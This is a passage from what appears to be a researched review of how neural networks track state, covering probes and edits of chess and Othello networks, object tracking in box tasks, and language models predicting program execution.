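Even an illegal move does not prove that the network's internal board was wrong. Moving a piece that isn't there, or one that belongs to the opponent, is good evidence that it was. But the most common errors included moving a piece that was blocked, or one that could not answer a check. A network could make those errors if it tracked the board correctly but applied the rules badly.

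### Why chess and Othello seem to disagree

Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of their networks the board found by the probe plays no causal role in choosing the next move. They built another adversary that plays whichever legal move most increases the probe's errors. Against the network trained on 10 million random games, it succeeded in 54.1 percent of games, less often than random play did. Only 14.4 percent of the network's illegal moves in those games would have been legal on the probe's board, so the probe was usually right when the network was wrong. Training the network and the probe together raised the probe's accuracy from 95.5 to almost 100 percent, but the original adversary still succeeded 97.6 percent of the time.

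This appears to contradict the Othello experiments, in which editing the network's internal board changed its moves. The choice of game can't explain the difference, because Karvonen's edits also worked in chess. His network had trained on human games, so successful edits don't require random training data either. Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, came closer still to Balogh and Jelasity's setup by training a 12-layer network on human chess games in the same notation. Their edits succeeded 88 percent of the time. They also report that the network's activations depend on the position, not the sequence of moves that led to it.

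The choice of layer is a more likely explanation. Balogh and Jelasity's probes read the last layer, where a network has little left to do except output its move. Nanda and colleagues edited every layer of Othello-GPT. In other experiments, edits confined to its last two layers had no effect. In Karvonen's 16-layer network, the probes' accuracy peaked around layer 12.

The methods also measure different things. An edit changes the network's activations directly, while an adversary changes the game and can make the probe misread the board without affecting whatever the network uses to choose its move. Balogh and Jelasity compared how the last layer's activations would have to change to correct the probe and to correct the move, and found the two directions almost at right angles. But unrelated directions in 768 dimensions are nearly always close to right angles, and the board could still have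 shaped the move at an earlier layer. Their results are good evidence that the networks don't choose their moves from the board that a probe reads at the last layer. Edits to the middle layers of the same networks would show whether they use a board there.

### Training for more consistent states

Ordinary training gives a transformer little reason to form a compact account of the state, because attention can always look up earlier tokens. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, add a reason. During training, a small helper network receives the transformer's last-layer activations $h_t$ and the next token, and predicts the activations $h_{t+1}$ that follow. The transformer learns to make this prediction easier while still predicting tokens:

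$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{token}} + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{activations}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{output}}$$

The last term penalises differences between token probabilities computed from the predicted activations and from the real ones. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the importance of the added terms. After training, the transformer works without the helper.

Teoh and colleagues prove that if both kinds of prediction were perfect, $h_t$ would contain everything in the history that helps predict the rest of the text. The transformer could compute the next token's probabilities from $h_t$, the helper could compute $h_{t+1}$ from $h_t$ and that token, and so on to the end. But a full copy of the history would also meet this condition, so the proof doesn't guarantee that two routes to the same intersection produce the same activations.

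On the random-walk taxi data, the method raised the compression score from 0.65 to 0.71 (a true map scores 1.00). With detours at 75 percent of turns, the share of valid routes rose from 85 to 95 percent. A simpler method that trains the network to predict several future tokens also reached 95 percent, with a compression score of only 0.64, so a network can become more robust to detours without better compression. Longer training may matter as much as the new method, since Teoh and colleagues trained on the data six times, while Vafa and colleagues, whose network scored 0.50, trained on it only once. The reconstructed map still had sparse, mostly local errors. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) also reports gains in compression and detour robustness on the shortest-route data.

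Another option is to train networks to output the complete state after every move, as the chess benchmark *Chess-World-Model* (2026) does. Balogh and Jelasity's joint training suggests that outputting an accurate board is not enough to make a network's moves legal.

### From worst cases to ordinary use

An adversary can prove that a network has gaps, but not how often ordinary use reaches them. Balogh and Jelasity's network, trained on 16 million human games, made legal moves 99.85 percent of the time in new human games. When test games started from positions in its training data, it failed in 10.7 percent of games against random play and in fewer than 40 percent against the adversary. When they started after 60 random legal moves, it failed in 49.5 percent against random play and 86.4 percent against the adversary. The network had seemed reliable partly because it steered games towards familiar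 positions.

Unusual histories can therefore cause many failures even when nobody is trying to provoke them. Long agent tasks probably produce such histories often, through failed commands, interruptions and the agent's own mistakes, so a success rate measured on typical histories is likely too optimistic. The adversary's rate is too pessimistic for most uses, because it comes from an opponent that can inspect the model's probabilities before every move. It is more relevant where someone can mislead the agent by choosing what it reads.

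Models that do well on consistency tests can also have weak spots. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, studied the version of Othello-GPT trained on random games, which had come close to a perfect score on Vafa and colleagues' tests. The total probability the model gave to illegal moves rose as games went on, reaching 7.1 percent at move 58. This would rarely affect a program that always plays the most likely move, but one that samples from the probabilities would sometimes play an illegal move.

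Cao and colleagues also tried to detect illegal moves by measuring how far the activations shift between consecutive moves. Given one illegal and one legal move, their measure ranked the illegal one as more suspicious about 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A detector based on it would miss many illegal moves or flag many legal ones.

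## How do language models follow objects when a text moves them around?

Othello-GPT predicts the next move after each move, so it always needs to know the state of the board. A model that reads ordinary text rarely needs to know where every object is to predict the next word, and most changes appear explicitly in the text, as in "put the key into the drawer". Researchers have disagreed since 2021 about whether such models track objects anyway.

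Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, reported early evidence that language models keep track of objects as a text moves or changes them. They studied BART and T5, transformers that process the whole input in both directions before generating any output, so the activations at an early word can contain information from later sentences. One of their datasets, Alchemy, describes seven beakers of coloured liquid and then gives instructions to drain, pour or mix them. Linear probes applied to the activations at the words that introduce each beaker identified the final contents of about 75 percent of beakers. With T5, the probes got all seven beakers right in 14.3 percent of cases.

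They also edited T5's activations. They ran the model on two versions of a text that ended by draining different beakers, then copied the activations for the second beaker from the second run into the first. The edited activations corresponded to a state that neither text described, with both beakers empty. The share of T5's next instructions that made sense in that state rose from 37.9 to 75.4 percent.

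The probe result was weaker than it looked. Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, pointed out that each instruction affects at most two of the seven beakers, so a program that always repeats the opening description would be right 62.7 percent of the time. In many other cases the beaker ends up empty, and a single instruction to drain it reveals this. These easy cases made up 87.6 percent of the test. The probe was right on 86.8 percent of them but on only 3.1 percent of the rest. The editing experiment also relied on draining. It shows that the activations for a beaker influence what the model writes next, but not that the model can combine several changes.

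### Seven boxes

Kim and Schuster designed a task without these shortcuts. The text states the contents of seven boxes, with up to three objects in each, and then lists up to 12 operations. Each operation puts a new object into a box, removes an object, or moves an object to another box. The model must complete a sentence such as "Box 1 contains" by naming every object in that box and no others.

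Suppose that Box 1 contains a key, Box 2 a cup and a map, and Box 3 a ring. Someone then puts a coin into Box 1, moves the map from Box 2 to Box 1, and removes the key from Box 1. All three operations affect Box 1, which now contains the coin and the map. One also affects Box 2, which now contains only the cup. None affects Box 3. A program that ignores the operations and copies the opening description would be right only about Box 3.

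Almost all of a model's correct answers can therefore come from copying. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) reports that Llama 7B, an open model from 2023, answered 28.7 percent of all questions correctly, with 97.9 percent on boxes that no operation had affected and 4.3 percent on boxes that had been affected. A version with extra training on arithmetic scored lower overall, at 27.6 percent, but slightly higher on the affected boxes, at 5.9 percent, so ranking the two models by overall score would put the worse tracker first.

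For this reason, both studies report accuracy separately for each number of operations on the box in question. Even an affected box can be easy, since putting an object in and taking it out again leaves the contents unchanged. Kim and Schuster therefore also separated the boxes by whether their final contents differed from their initial contents.

When a box's contents had changed, GPT-3 and Flan-T5 mostly repeated the opening description. One version of GPT-3.5 did better. After seven operations on a box, it still gave the exact contents more than a quarter of the time. Its accuracy fell quickly towards chance when the text included operations that don't name the objects, such as "Move contents of Box 2 to Box 1".

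Smaller models can learn the task. T5 was almost always right after training on examples. When it trained only on examples with at most two operations, it was still right more than 45 percent of the time on texts with more operations. A T5 with no earlier training on language learned little more than to answer that the box was empty.

### Does training on code help?

Kim and Schuster suspected that training on code explained why GPT-3.5 tracked objects better than GPT-3. They compared six versions of the models, and the three with substantial training on code did better than the three trained mainly on text. One of the code-trained versions had no training on human feedback, so feedback could not explain the gap. Predicting a program is hard without following the values of its variables, so training on code might teach a model to track things in general. But OpenAI had published little about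 how the versions differed.

Kim and colleagues compared open models with versions that had received additional training on code. The code versions of Llama 2 with 13 and 70 billion parameters did better on questions about affected boxes, as did the code version of the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The smallest Llama 2 and Gemma gained little and mostly did no better than guessing. The best model, a 70-billion-parameter Code Llama also trained to follow instructions, answered 64.9 percent of these questions correctly. Extra training on mathematics brought no consistent gain, though the mathematics datasets were often far smaller. The results show that a large amount of additional code helps on this task, but they don't show that only code would help, because no model in the comparison received an equal amount of extra ordinary text.

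Simple stories may require far less. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, used short stories about someone tidying a room, with up to four objects and four places. They checked which of two continuations a model assigned a higher probability, such as one where the character takes her wallet from the box where she left it and one where she takes it from a bag. On the same stories, 43 people who had 40 seconds to read and 15 to answer were right 79.3 percent of the time. Pythia, a family of open models, reached the human level at 410 million parameters, and models with about 70 billion were nearly perfect. Replacing the names of the objects with made-up words changed the scores by no more than three percentage points.

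These findings don't settle the role of code, because the small models' training data included some. The question is also easier than the one about boxes. In Drożdż and Heilbron's example stories, the answer is always the last place the text gives for the object, so a model only has to find one sentence. To say what a box contains, a model has to collect objects from several sentences and leave out any that have been removed.

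### Matching objects to boxes

Even when nothing moves, a model has to connect each object with its box, which researchers call binding. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) propose that the model adds a shared label, called a binding ID, to the activations for each object and its box. If a text places the apple in Box F and the computer in Box Q, the activations for "apple" and "F" contain one label, and those for "computer" and "Q" contain another. To answer a question about Box F, the model retrieves the object whose label matches that of F. If researchers exchange the activations for the two objects, the model still connects each object with its original box, because the label moves with the object's activations.

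The label seems to depend largely on where the pair comes in the list. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, traced retrieval in Llama 7B with texts that had seven boxes and no operations. They patched the connections between individual attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, and found 72 heads that work in four steps. For the question "Box F contains the", the steps are:

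1. At the first mention of F, some heads gather information about its clause, including the clause's position in the list.
2. At the F in the question, other heads attend to the first F and copy the position.
3. At the last token, "the", a third group of heads takes the position from the F in the question.
4. A fourth group uses the position to attend to "apple" and makes it more likely as the next word.

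Researchers call this pattern look-back retrieval. With all other heads disabled, these 72 heads matched the full model's accuracy of 66 percent, compared with 14 percent for guessing among the objects. The version of Llama with extra training on arithmetic reached 82 percent, largely with the same heads. Yet it scored only 5.9 percent on affected boxes, so a model can retrieve a stated pair well and still be unable to follow changes.

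Position becomes unreliable in long lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, showed this by patching between texts that listed the same people, food and drinks in different pairs:

| Place in the list | Original text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |

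The question in the original text is what Tim loves, and in the second text it is what Ann loves. Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran the model on the original text but replaced the last token's activations, just before the model retrieves its answer, with those from the second text. If those activations carry a position, they point to the second pair, and the model should answer "jam". If they carry the name from the second question, the model should look for Ann and answer "ale". If they already point to a particular word, the answer should be "pie".

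All three kinds of information mattered. In a small Gemma model with 20 groups in the list, position almost completely determined the answer at the start and end of the list, but only about 20 percent of the time in the middle. There, the position signal was spread over neighbouring positions, and the model relied more on the name and the direct pointer. Nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

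### Do models update the boxes as they read?

In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined what happens inside general language models when the contents of the boxes change. They worked mainly with CodeLlama-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on code, and repeated parts of the work on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-70B.

A model could update a record of what is in all seven boxes as it reads, or it could gather information only after reading the question, and only about the box the question is about. The activations just before the answer might contain the location of every object in the first case, but should contain only the contents of that one box in the second.

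Tang and colleagues trained two sets of linear probes on the last token of the question, with one probe in each set for each of the 100 possible objects. The first set covered the whole world, predicting which box each object was in, or that it was in none. For objects mentioned in the text, these probes were right less than 30 percent of the time, with chance at about 12 percent. The second set predicted only whether each object was in the queried box, and its accuracy was close to 90 percent, with chance at 50 percent. A third set showed that the activations record which objects the text has mentioned, but don't sort them by box. Results for Llama-3.1-70B were similar.

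The 90 percent figure overstates how well the probes work, because most of the objects in a text are not in the queried box and a probe gets credit for each one it rules out. The probes found 63 percent of the objects that were in the box, and 57 percent of the objects they placed in the box were actually there. Similar probes applied at the box number in the question, just before the last few words, found 36 percent of the objects, and only 9 percent of their placements were correct. The model therefore seems to assemble the contents of the box at the very end, when it has to answer.

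Perhaps the model stores a record of a box's new contents at each operation and retrieves the latest record when asked. Tang and colleagues looked for such records at the box numbers in the operations, and the probes again did poorly. In Llama-3.1-70B, the probes found 51 percent of the objects, but only 15 percent of the placements they predicted were right. However, the researchers searched only the final layer in this part of the study, and in the board-game networks the state was easier to find and edit in earlier layers.

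Probes for the box's earlier and final states did best at around the same depth, which suggests that the model handles the operations in parallel. If it instead processed them in order once it reached the question, starting with the opening contents in a low layer and applying each operation in a higher layer than the last, earlier states should be easiest to read in earlier layers. Small transformers trained on permutations, by contrast, do combine updates layer by layer.

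Tang and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the wording, since each operation in their texts names both the object and the box. In the example with the key, three sentences link the key, the coin and the map to Box 1, and another removes the key. The model can consider these sentences in any order and still find that the coin and the map remain. This method fails when operations don't name their objects. In an example from *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking* (Fagnou, Caillon and colleagues, 2024), the contents of box A move to box B, a book goes into A, and the contents of B then move back to A. An apple that started in A ends up there again, but no operation mentions it, so a model has to follow the boxes in sequence. GPT-3.5 had trouble with operations of this kind.

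Unlike Othello-GPT, a model that reads about boxes also gains little from keeping track of what is in every box as it reads. A box's contents matter little until the model has to answer a question about that box, and which box that will be can't be predicted.

Models retrieve an object added by a "put" operation much as they retrieve one from the opening description. Tang and colleagues traced the heads responsible for retrieving an added object and found the same four steps. Many of the heads active at the last token were the same for both kinds of sentence. The heads that connect an object with its box were mostly different, but could largely replace one another. For both kinds of sentence, the model also passes on position in the same part of its activations.

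### Removing an object from everywhere

Removal is harder to trace because it leaves a word out of the answer. Tang and colleagues first compared texts with and without a sentence that removes an object. In most models, adding the sentence made that object less likely as the next word relative to other objects in the text. The effect was weaker but still present when the question was about a box that had never held the object. Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, which the researchers class as models without code training, also showed the effect, so code training is probably not its cause.

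To find the signal responsible, the researchers then trained a probe for each pair of object and box to read whether the object had never been in the box, was there now, or had been removed. In "Remove the jar from Box 2", the probes could read the removal at both "jar" and "2". To find out which signal the model used, the researchers erased the directions that the probes read, one layer at a time. The model often included the jar in its answer again when they erased the directions at "jar" in the early layers, but the jar stayed out of the answer when they erased them at "2".

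The model therefore relies on a "remove" tag attached to the object. A transformer like this one draws only on earlier tokens, so the tag at "jar" cannot depend on the box number, which comes later in the sentence. The tag suppresses the jar in answers about every box. This could not show up in the original task because no two boxes ever contained the same kind of object, so removing the jar from every box always gave the same result as removing it from its own box.

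A signal that connected the removal with a particular box would be safer, and the probes found one at the box number. But their accuracy in reading it fell roughly linearly as the number of operations in the text grew, while the tag on the object stayed about equally clear. Erasing the box-specific signal had no effect on how the model handled the removed object, even in texts with a single operation, so the signal's weakening probably doesn't directly cause the errors.

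If removal works this way, a model should fail in three situations that the original task never included. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 texts for each and counted how often the model wrongly left the object out:

| Situation | Example | Correct answer | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text removes an object from a box it is not in | The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | The hat | 84% | 49% |
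| Two boxes contain the same kind of object | Box 0 has a pill, and Box 3 has a jar and a pill. Remove the pill from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | The jar and the pill | 56% | 27% |
| An object leaves one box and later enters another | Box 0 has an apple, and Box 1 has a peach. Remove the peach from Box 1. Put the peach into Box 0. What is in Box 0? | The apple and the peach | 62% | 1% |

The first row is the least clear evidence because the instruction is impossible to carry out, and a person might take it as a slip and assume that the hat is gone. The second row is unambiguous and resembles ordinary work on a computer. For example, an agent might delete notes.txt from one folder while another folder contains a different file with the same name. A model that tags the name as removed could then omit the other file when listing what remains, though nobody has tested this case directly.

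Erasing the tag put the missing object back in 66 percent of CodeLlama-13B's failures in the first situation and 73 percent in the second, which is good evidence that the tag caused many of these failures. Erasing it helped in only 24 percent of failures when the object had left and come back. In that case, the correct answer also depends on which operation came last, and the tag contains no information about order.

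The tag is only part of the explanation. A move also marks the object as removed, and it connects the object with its new box. If the tag ruled an object out entirely, a model could never find anything that had moved, so the tag presumably makes the model less likely to choose the object, but other evidence can outweigh it. Tang and colleagues tried to trace how the tag influences the answer but could not.

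The models were also not at their best in these experiments. Most of the prompts contained no instructions or worked examples, and without them CodeLlama-13B gave the exact contents of an affected, non-empty box between 2 and 29 percent of the time, depending on the number of operations. With two worked examples, Llama-3.1-70B was right 91 percent of the time after one operation on the box and 57 percent after seven. Worked examples may also change the method a model uses. Without them, removing an object in CodeLlama-13B affected its answers about neighbouring boxes more than its answers about distant ones, but with two examples this difference largely disappeared. None of the models wrote out reasoning before answering, and all of them are open models with at most 70 billion parameters, far weaker than the leading models of 2026.

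The evidence against models keeping a running account of the boxes comes mainly from linear probes, and mostly from a single token. These probes could miss an account that is spread over many tokens or that uses categories the researchers didn't try. Linear probes on Othello-GPT failed for the second reason until Nanda and colleagues replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours".

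The case of the returning object is a separate test, because a model that applied the operations in order would put the peach back. CodeLlama-13B left it out 62 percent of the time, which supports the view that it does not work through the operations in sequence. Llama-3.1-70B almost never made that mistake, so it must use the order of the operations to some extent, even though probing showed no sign that it updates the boxes step by step.

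## Can language models follow the variables of a running program?

Computer programs are a good test of state tracking because an interpreter, the software that runs them, can record the value of every variable after every line. Researchers can therefore check a model's answer at any point in the run. Programs also demand more calculation than most of the texts about boxes, where each sentence named the object that moved. What a line of code does often depends on values that the text never states, as in this short Python function:

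```
def add_up(numbers):
    total = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n > total:
            total = total + n
    return total
```

Given the list 2, 5, 4, 9, the loop runs four times:

| n | total before | Is n greater than total? | total after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | yes | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | yes | 7 |
| 4 | 7 | no | 7 |
| 9 | 7 | yes | 16 |

The function returns 16, but someone guessing from its name would say 20, the sum of the list. For the list 1, 2, 4, 8, summing would give the right answer, because each number is greater than the total so far. A correct output is therefore weak evidence that a model has followed the run, unless the test includes cases where the obvious guess fails.

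### Looking for the state in the activations

*Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023) uses probes to test whether a network represents states that its training text leaves out. Jin and Rinard trained a 350-million-parameter transformer on 500,000 random programs in Karel, a teaching language for steering a robot around a grid. The programs used five commands, which move the robot forward, turn it left or right, and put down or pick up a marker. Each training text showed five grids before and after the program ran, followed by the program, but not the grids' intermediate states. Given new pairs of grids, the network wrote a correct program 92.4 percent of the time.

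As the network wrote each command, the probes predicted where the robot would now be relative to its starting point, which way it would face, and whether an obstacle would be in front of it. On average across these three facts, a linear probe was right 63.2 percent of the time and the most flexible non-linear probe 82.3 percent.

The activations might contain only the starting grids and a list of the commands, and the probe might be learning to run the program. To test this, Jin and Rinard gave the commands new meanings, ran the same programs again, and trained new probes to read the new states from the original activations. Probes that work from a list of commands should learn the new meanings about as easily as the original ones, but if the network represents the robot's actual state, the probes should do better with the original meanings.

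| Meaning of the commands | Linear probe | Most flexible probe |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.2% | 82.3% |
| Left and right turns swapped | 57.3% | 80.6% |
| All five commands changed | 53.1% | 76.1% |

The probes were more accurate with the original meanings, so they probably weren't computing the robot's state entirely by themselves. Swapping the turns is the fairer comparison because the robot's path becomes a mirror image, which is about as hard to work out as the original. When all five commands change, four of them turn the robot instead of two, which may make its direction harder to follow whatever the network represents. The flexible probe lost only 1.7 points when the turns were swapped. It may have run the program itself, or it may have read the real state and converted it into the mirror image. The linear probe's loss of 5.9 points is better evidence that the network represents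 the real state, because a linear probe can compute less by itself.

Jin and Rinard did not edit the robot's state in the activations, so their study doesn't show that the network uses it to choose the next command. Their programs also had no loops or conditions.

### From predicting outputs to following new rules

Most tests of larger models score only their answers. *CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could predict the outputs of 800 Python functions, each 3 to 13 lines long. GPT-4 with written reasoning was right 81 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for Code Llama 34B. According to *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues, 2025), another early benchmark, REval, measured whether a model's reasoning stayed consistent over a sequence of increasingly difficult tasks.

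Short functions have since become easy for language models. An open model with 32 billion parameters scored 94.3 percent on CRUXEval in September 2025. Newer tests are harder. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) extends the task to longer runs and intermediate states, and allows no tools.

High scores might still reflect familiarity with common code. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2026) by changing the rules of a small language similar to C. They gave each model a program and the formal rules, then asked for the final value of every variable. In one version, familiar symbols swapped meanings, so that + subtracted and > meant "less than". Under those rules, the loop above would return 0, because no number in the list is less than the starting total. In another version, the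 operations stayed the same but were written with unfamiliar symbols from the ancient Caucasian Albanian script.

These are the results for 162 short programs, with the rules in the more detailed of two notations:

| Model | Usual meanings | Exchanged meanings | Unfamiliar symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 79% | 99% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 63% | 95% |
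| QwQ 32B | 98% | 7% | 86% |

Most models did much better with unfamiliar symbols than with familiar ones that had changed meaning. They could apply rules they had just read, but a symbol's usual meaning interfered. Notation also mattered, since QwQ scored 71 percent on the exchanged meanings when the rules were written in the other notation. Written reasoning raised the scores of older models by up to about 50 points under the usual rules, but those models still got no more than 8 percent of the programs right when the meanings were exchanged.

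Gemini 2.5 Pro's near-perfect scores on short programs show that a model can apply the exchanged meanings instead of the usual ones, but Gemini was less reliable on complicated programs. On programs translated from competition solutions, typically 106 lines long, it scored 94 percent with the usual meanings and 87 percent with the exchanged ones. On randomly generated programs, typically 794 lines long, it scored 69 and 39 percent respectively. Typical runs had a similar number of steps in the two sets, 180 and 190, so run length can't explain most of the drop. The random programs had more deeply nested conditions and loops, and many more dependencies between variables.

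Thimmaiah and colleagues also asked the models for the complete run, with every rule the program applied and every intermediate state. Even on the short programs, no model got more than 35 percent of these runs exactly right. One missing rule makes the whole answer wrong, so a model can get a run wrong without losing track of the variables. Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always gave the correct final values for programs whose full runs it usually couldn't write out in this form. All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so later models may do much better.

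### What goes wrong in written simulations

The reasoning that a model writes before its answer shows where its simulation of a program first goes wrong. Abdollahi and colleagues collected this reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 on 427 Python programs. Each program had five ordinary inputs, five extreme ones such as empty or very long lists, and two invalid ones. The models were right 85 to 98 percent of the time, depending on the model, the source of the programs and the type of input.

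The researchers sorted the failures into nine types:

- errors in calculation
- errors in positions within a list or string
- errors in conditions and loops
- skipped lines
- misread inputs
- misunderstood built-in functions
- invented values or error messages
- failure to check a fact or follow the program's logic
- a wrong final answer after correct reasoning

Calculation errors made up nearly half of the failures on valid inputs. In one, Gemini worked out 2 + 3 + 1 + 4/2 as 9 instead of 8, and the mistake carried over into later values. Mistakes about which lines would run were much less common. For example, one loop was set to count down from −11 to 0, which is impossible, so it should not have run at all, but Claude listed eleven passes through it. In another case, Gemini built the string "aaayyyaba" correctly and then reported it as "aaayyyaab", so a wrong answer doesn't always mean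 that the model lost the state.

A model that miscalculates one value can still be following the program correctly. Abdollahi and colleagues therefore took 439 failures caused by calculation errors, supplied the correct result at the point of the mistake, and asked the models to continue. This fixed 58 percent of them. The rest included cases where a model did not use the result properly or made a new mistake later. An agent with a calculator might gain less, because the researchers already knew which calculation was wrong.

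### Training on recorded runs

Ordinary training on code shows a model the text of programs but seldom the values of their variables as they run. In *CWM*, Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team (2025) added those values to the training data for Code World Model, the 32-billion-parameter model that scored 94.3 percent on CRUXEval. The team ran more than 120 million Python functions and recorded the variables' values before each line ran. It also recorded runs of competition solutions and of tests from large software projects, and had another model rewrite many of the records in ordinary language.

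Each record, called an execution trace, alternates between the variables and the next line of code. To save space, a variable that has not changed appears as two dots. At the third pass through the loop above, the trace would show 4 for n and two dots for total, which is still 7. The model learns to predict both the next line and the values after it. It simulates a program by writing out each state in turn.

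In a smaller model with 8 billion parameters, adding the traces to training raised the score on predicting CRUXEval outputs from 44.6 to 73.9 percent. But learning to follow small functions did not by itself make the model a better programming agent. Its success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems that an agent has to fix, was 18.4 percent with the traces and 18.6 percent without them. Adding three million records of agents working on code raised that rate to 22.1 percent.

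In *Debugging code world models*, Rahmani (2026) found that Code World Model had particular trouble with strings, or pieces of text. When it wrote out full traces for CRUXEval, it was right 85.0 percent of the time. Strings made up 46 percent of the correct outputs but 73 percent of the wrong answers, leaving aside traces that ran out of space. Rahmani then tested chains of simple functions, each applied to the result of the one before. The model made no mistakes on 70 five-function chains involving numbers, lists and other types of data. On chains of string functions, it was right 75 percent of the time with two functions and 25 percent with five.

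The model handled these string functions correctly about 95 percent of the time when each appeared alone. If errors at each step were independent, it would have completed five in a row about 77 percent of the time (0.95⁵). It did worse than that, so something about the chains must have made individual steps harder. Rahmani suggests the cause is how the model divides text into tokens. For example, "-." is one token on its own but is split between tokens inside "a-.-.b", so the model may fail to find it there.

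Writing out every state also uses a lot of text, and some programs exceeded the 8,000-token limit before they finished. In *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python*, Beck, Gehring and colleagues (2026) trained models to skip ahead instead. A debugger pauses a program at a chosen line and shows its variables. Their neural debugger predicts what a debugger would show, without running the program. It can move to the next line, step over a function call, or jump to a later line.

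After further training on debugger records, Code World Model predicted the next state correctly more than 90 percent of the time for each of the main actions. When it skipped to the end of a CRUXEval function, it gave the correct output 77.9 percent of the time, or 83.2 percent if the prompt included the line that returns the result. Beck and colleagues compare this with 58.1 percent for the original model in one of its trace formats. The 58.1 percent figure is far below the original model's headline score of 94.3 percent and Rahmani's 85.0 percent, so comparisons between models on this benchmark mean little unless they use the same format.

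The neural debugger became less accurate as it skipped more of the run. Most of its errors were in the values of variables, and it usually predicted the next line correctly. Rahmani found the opposite in long programs that only rearranged the values of five variables, where Code World Model usually failed by writing the wrong next line. When Rahmani supplied the correct line each time, the model still had the right values 90 percent of the time after 128 rearrangements. The lines in those programs look almost identical, which probably makes the next one harder to identify than in ordinary code.

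Neural debuggers can also work backwards from a given output to suggest an input that would produce it, whereas an ordinary debugger can step backwards only through a run it has recorded. Often more than one input is valid. For instance, the example function returns 16 for the list 7, 9 as well as for the original list. The neural debugger based on Code World Model found a valid input for 66.5 percent of CRUXEval functions.

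### Why simulate a program that an agent could run?

A model that simulates a program instead of running it can get the result wrong. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the benefit of running code a model can get by simulating it. They first trained models on execution traces rewritten as explanations in ordinary language, which raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's CRUXEval score from 48.5 to 75.5 percent. They then rewarded correct predictions of outputs using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many problems and training makes successful attempts more likely.

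The models also learned to predict what their own programs would do. For solutions to one set of competition problems, Code World Model's accuracy rose from 57.7 to 80.2 percent. Maimon and colleagues then had it write a solution, simulate the solution on the example tests in the problem, and revise it if the predicted outputs were wrong. The share of problems it solved, judged by hidden tests, was:

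| Method | CodeContests problems | LiveCodeBench problems |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained only to solve problems, no revision | 60.8% | 61.0% |
| Revision after simulated runs | 63.2% | 62.3% |
| Revision after real runs | 65.3% | 63.8% |

On the CodeContests problems, the model that simulated its own code solved 57.8 percent with its first drafts. Revision fixed 10.4 percent of all solutions and broke 5.0 percent, for a net gain of 5.4 points. A model trained solely to solve problems wrote better first drafts, so more than half of that gain went to catching up with it. After revision, the simulating model led by 2.4 points, about half the advantage that actually running the code provided.

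The method also depends on the training. In tests by Maimon and colleagues, the original Code World Model and another open model, Qwen3-32B, both solved fewer problems on the first try with the same procedure than without it. They often predicted the outputs wrongly and ignored the feedback.

Simulation is most attractive when running the code is slow, risky or impossible. Maimon and colleagues note that programs can need elaborate setup and that some machine-learning tasks take up to nine hours. Beck and colleagues add that a neural debugger can work on unfinished code. But programs that run for hours usually do far more calculation than a model can write out, and Maimon and colleagues name heavy calculation as the main weakness of their method. The method's gains come from single-file competition problems, which are usually quick to run, so an agent with an interpreter should normally run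 such programs instead of simulating them.

Simulation could still help an agent decide whether to run a command that it can't undo, such as one that deletes files. The traces used to train Code World Model provide little direct practice at this, because they leave out global variables and any effects outside the program. The model was also trained on millions of records of agents running commands and reading the results, but these records show each command's output, not everything the command changed.

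## How much state can a network compute in a single pass?

Code World Model follows a program by writing out one state after another. A model that answers immediately must compute the state within its layers, and the number of layers doesn't grow with the length of the history. Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computation they require, helps determine which kinds of state tracking a fixed number of layers can perform.

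### From a light switch to five balls

Mathematicians call a sequence of updates a word, and the task of working out its combined effect the word problem. In their paper on state-space models, Merrill and colleagues use it as a formal definition of state tracking. It starts with a finite set $M$ of updates and a rule for combining any two of them into a single update that is also in $M$. One member of $M$ leaves the world unchanged, and the grouping of updates must not affect the result:

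$$(a \cdot b) \cdot c = a \cdot (b \cdot c)$$

Given a sequence $m_0 m_1 \cdots m_k$ of any length, the solver must find the one member of $M$ that has the same effect.

For the light switch, $M$ contains 0 (do nothing) and 1 (flip), which combine by addition, with 1 + 1 = 0. Finding whether the number of flips is odd or even is called the parity problem. For five balls in a row, $M$ contains all 120 rearrangements.

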